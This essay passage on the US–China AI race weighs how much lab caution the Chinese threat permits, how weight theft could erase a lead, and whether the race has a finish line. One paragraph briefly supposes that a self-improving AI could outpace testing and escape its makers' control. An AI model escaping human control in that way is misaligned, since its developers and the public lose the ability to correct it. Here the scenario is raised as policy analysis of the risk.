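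Most of the apparent disagreement between Alexander and Lifland about whether China limits American caution comes from their considering different amounts of caution. Testing and disclosure delay labs by only days, so fear of China is a bad reason to refuse them. A pause of a few months would risk finding that the American lead is shorter than believed, and a slowdown of several years needs China's agreement. Commercial rivalry can therefore explain why labs move as fast as they do today, while China still limits how much they could safely slow down. How much caution someone wants depends on how dangerous they think AI is, which can't be determined by measuring the lead.

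In *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Brookings put that question to Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan in September. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI than about reaching AGI, an American lab that gave up two months at the frontier would lose less ground to China than to OpenAI.

### A lead that others can copy

All of these calculations assume that the leader can keep what it has built. RAND's doubts about the labs' security suggest that a determined state could steal a model's weights, and a seven-month lead could then disappear overnight. The money spent on going faster would then have helped both countries. Someone who wants to stay ahead of China should therefore want better security before more speed, and a lab may protect its lead by taking six weeks to improve its security.

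Safety rules can help protect the American lead. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Alexander calls it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation, and says that people worried about AI safety pushed for such measures when no other political group showed equal interest. If the rules prevented one theft, they would lengthen the American lead by far more than the few days they delay developers.

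Theft would not make the two countries equal, though. China would need chips to run a stolen model, and with about a seventh of America's computing power it could run far fewer copies. The model would also go out of date within months unless China used it to speed up its own research. China would gain most from stealing a model that was good at building better models, the kind the leading labs are now trying to build.

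### Is there a finish line?

People who talk about winning the AI race assume that it ends. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander points out that nobody won the race for electricity, cars or computers in a way that changed the balance of power. Edison and Ford got rich, and every developed country now has electricity and cars. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. With most military technology, as with the stealth bomber, a country that is behind has a slightly worse version.

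He thinks AI would have a finish line only if a system crossed a threshold and then improved itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. In that case, he argues, its makers would have no time to test each version before the next and would probably lose control of it. He accuses many people of inconsistently calling AI an ordinary technology when someone asks for safety rules and a race that America must win when someone asks for a delay.

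The accusation is fair, but the objection was stronger when he made it, in the days of GPT-4. AI now does a growing share of the work of improving AI. A lead might turn into a lasting advantage over a year or two, instead of overnight as he imagined. Lifland and his colleagues expect something like this and want more caution because of it.

Some of the competition may also have no end point. Colin Kahl, a former American under secretary of defence, told the Carnegie Endowment that a major concern is China dominating the world's AI systems, from chips to applications. Countries could compete for that position for decades, as they do over telecoms networks. Price and reliability would matter as much as having the best model, and falling a few months behind the leading models would rarely decide the outcome.

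If nobody can win the AI race for good, governments lose their best reason to hurry, but companies keep most of theirs. A lab with the best model gains customers, staff and investors right away, even if another lab passes it the next month, so Anthropic and OpenAI would still have reason to compete.
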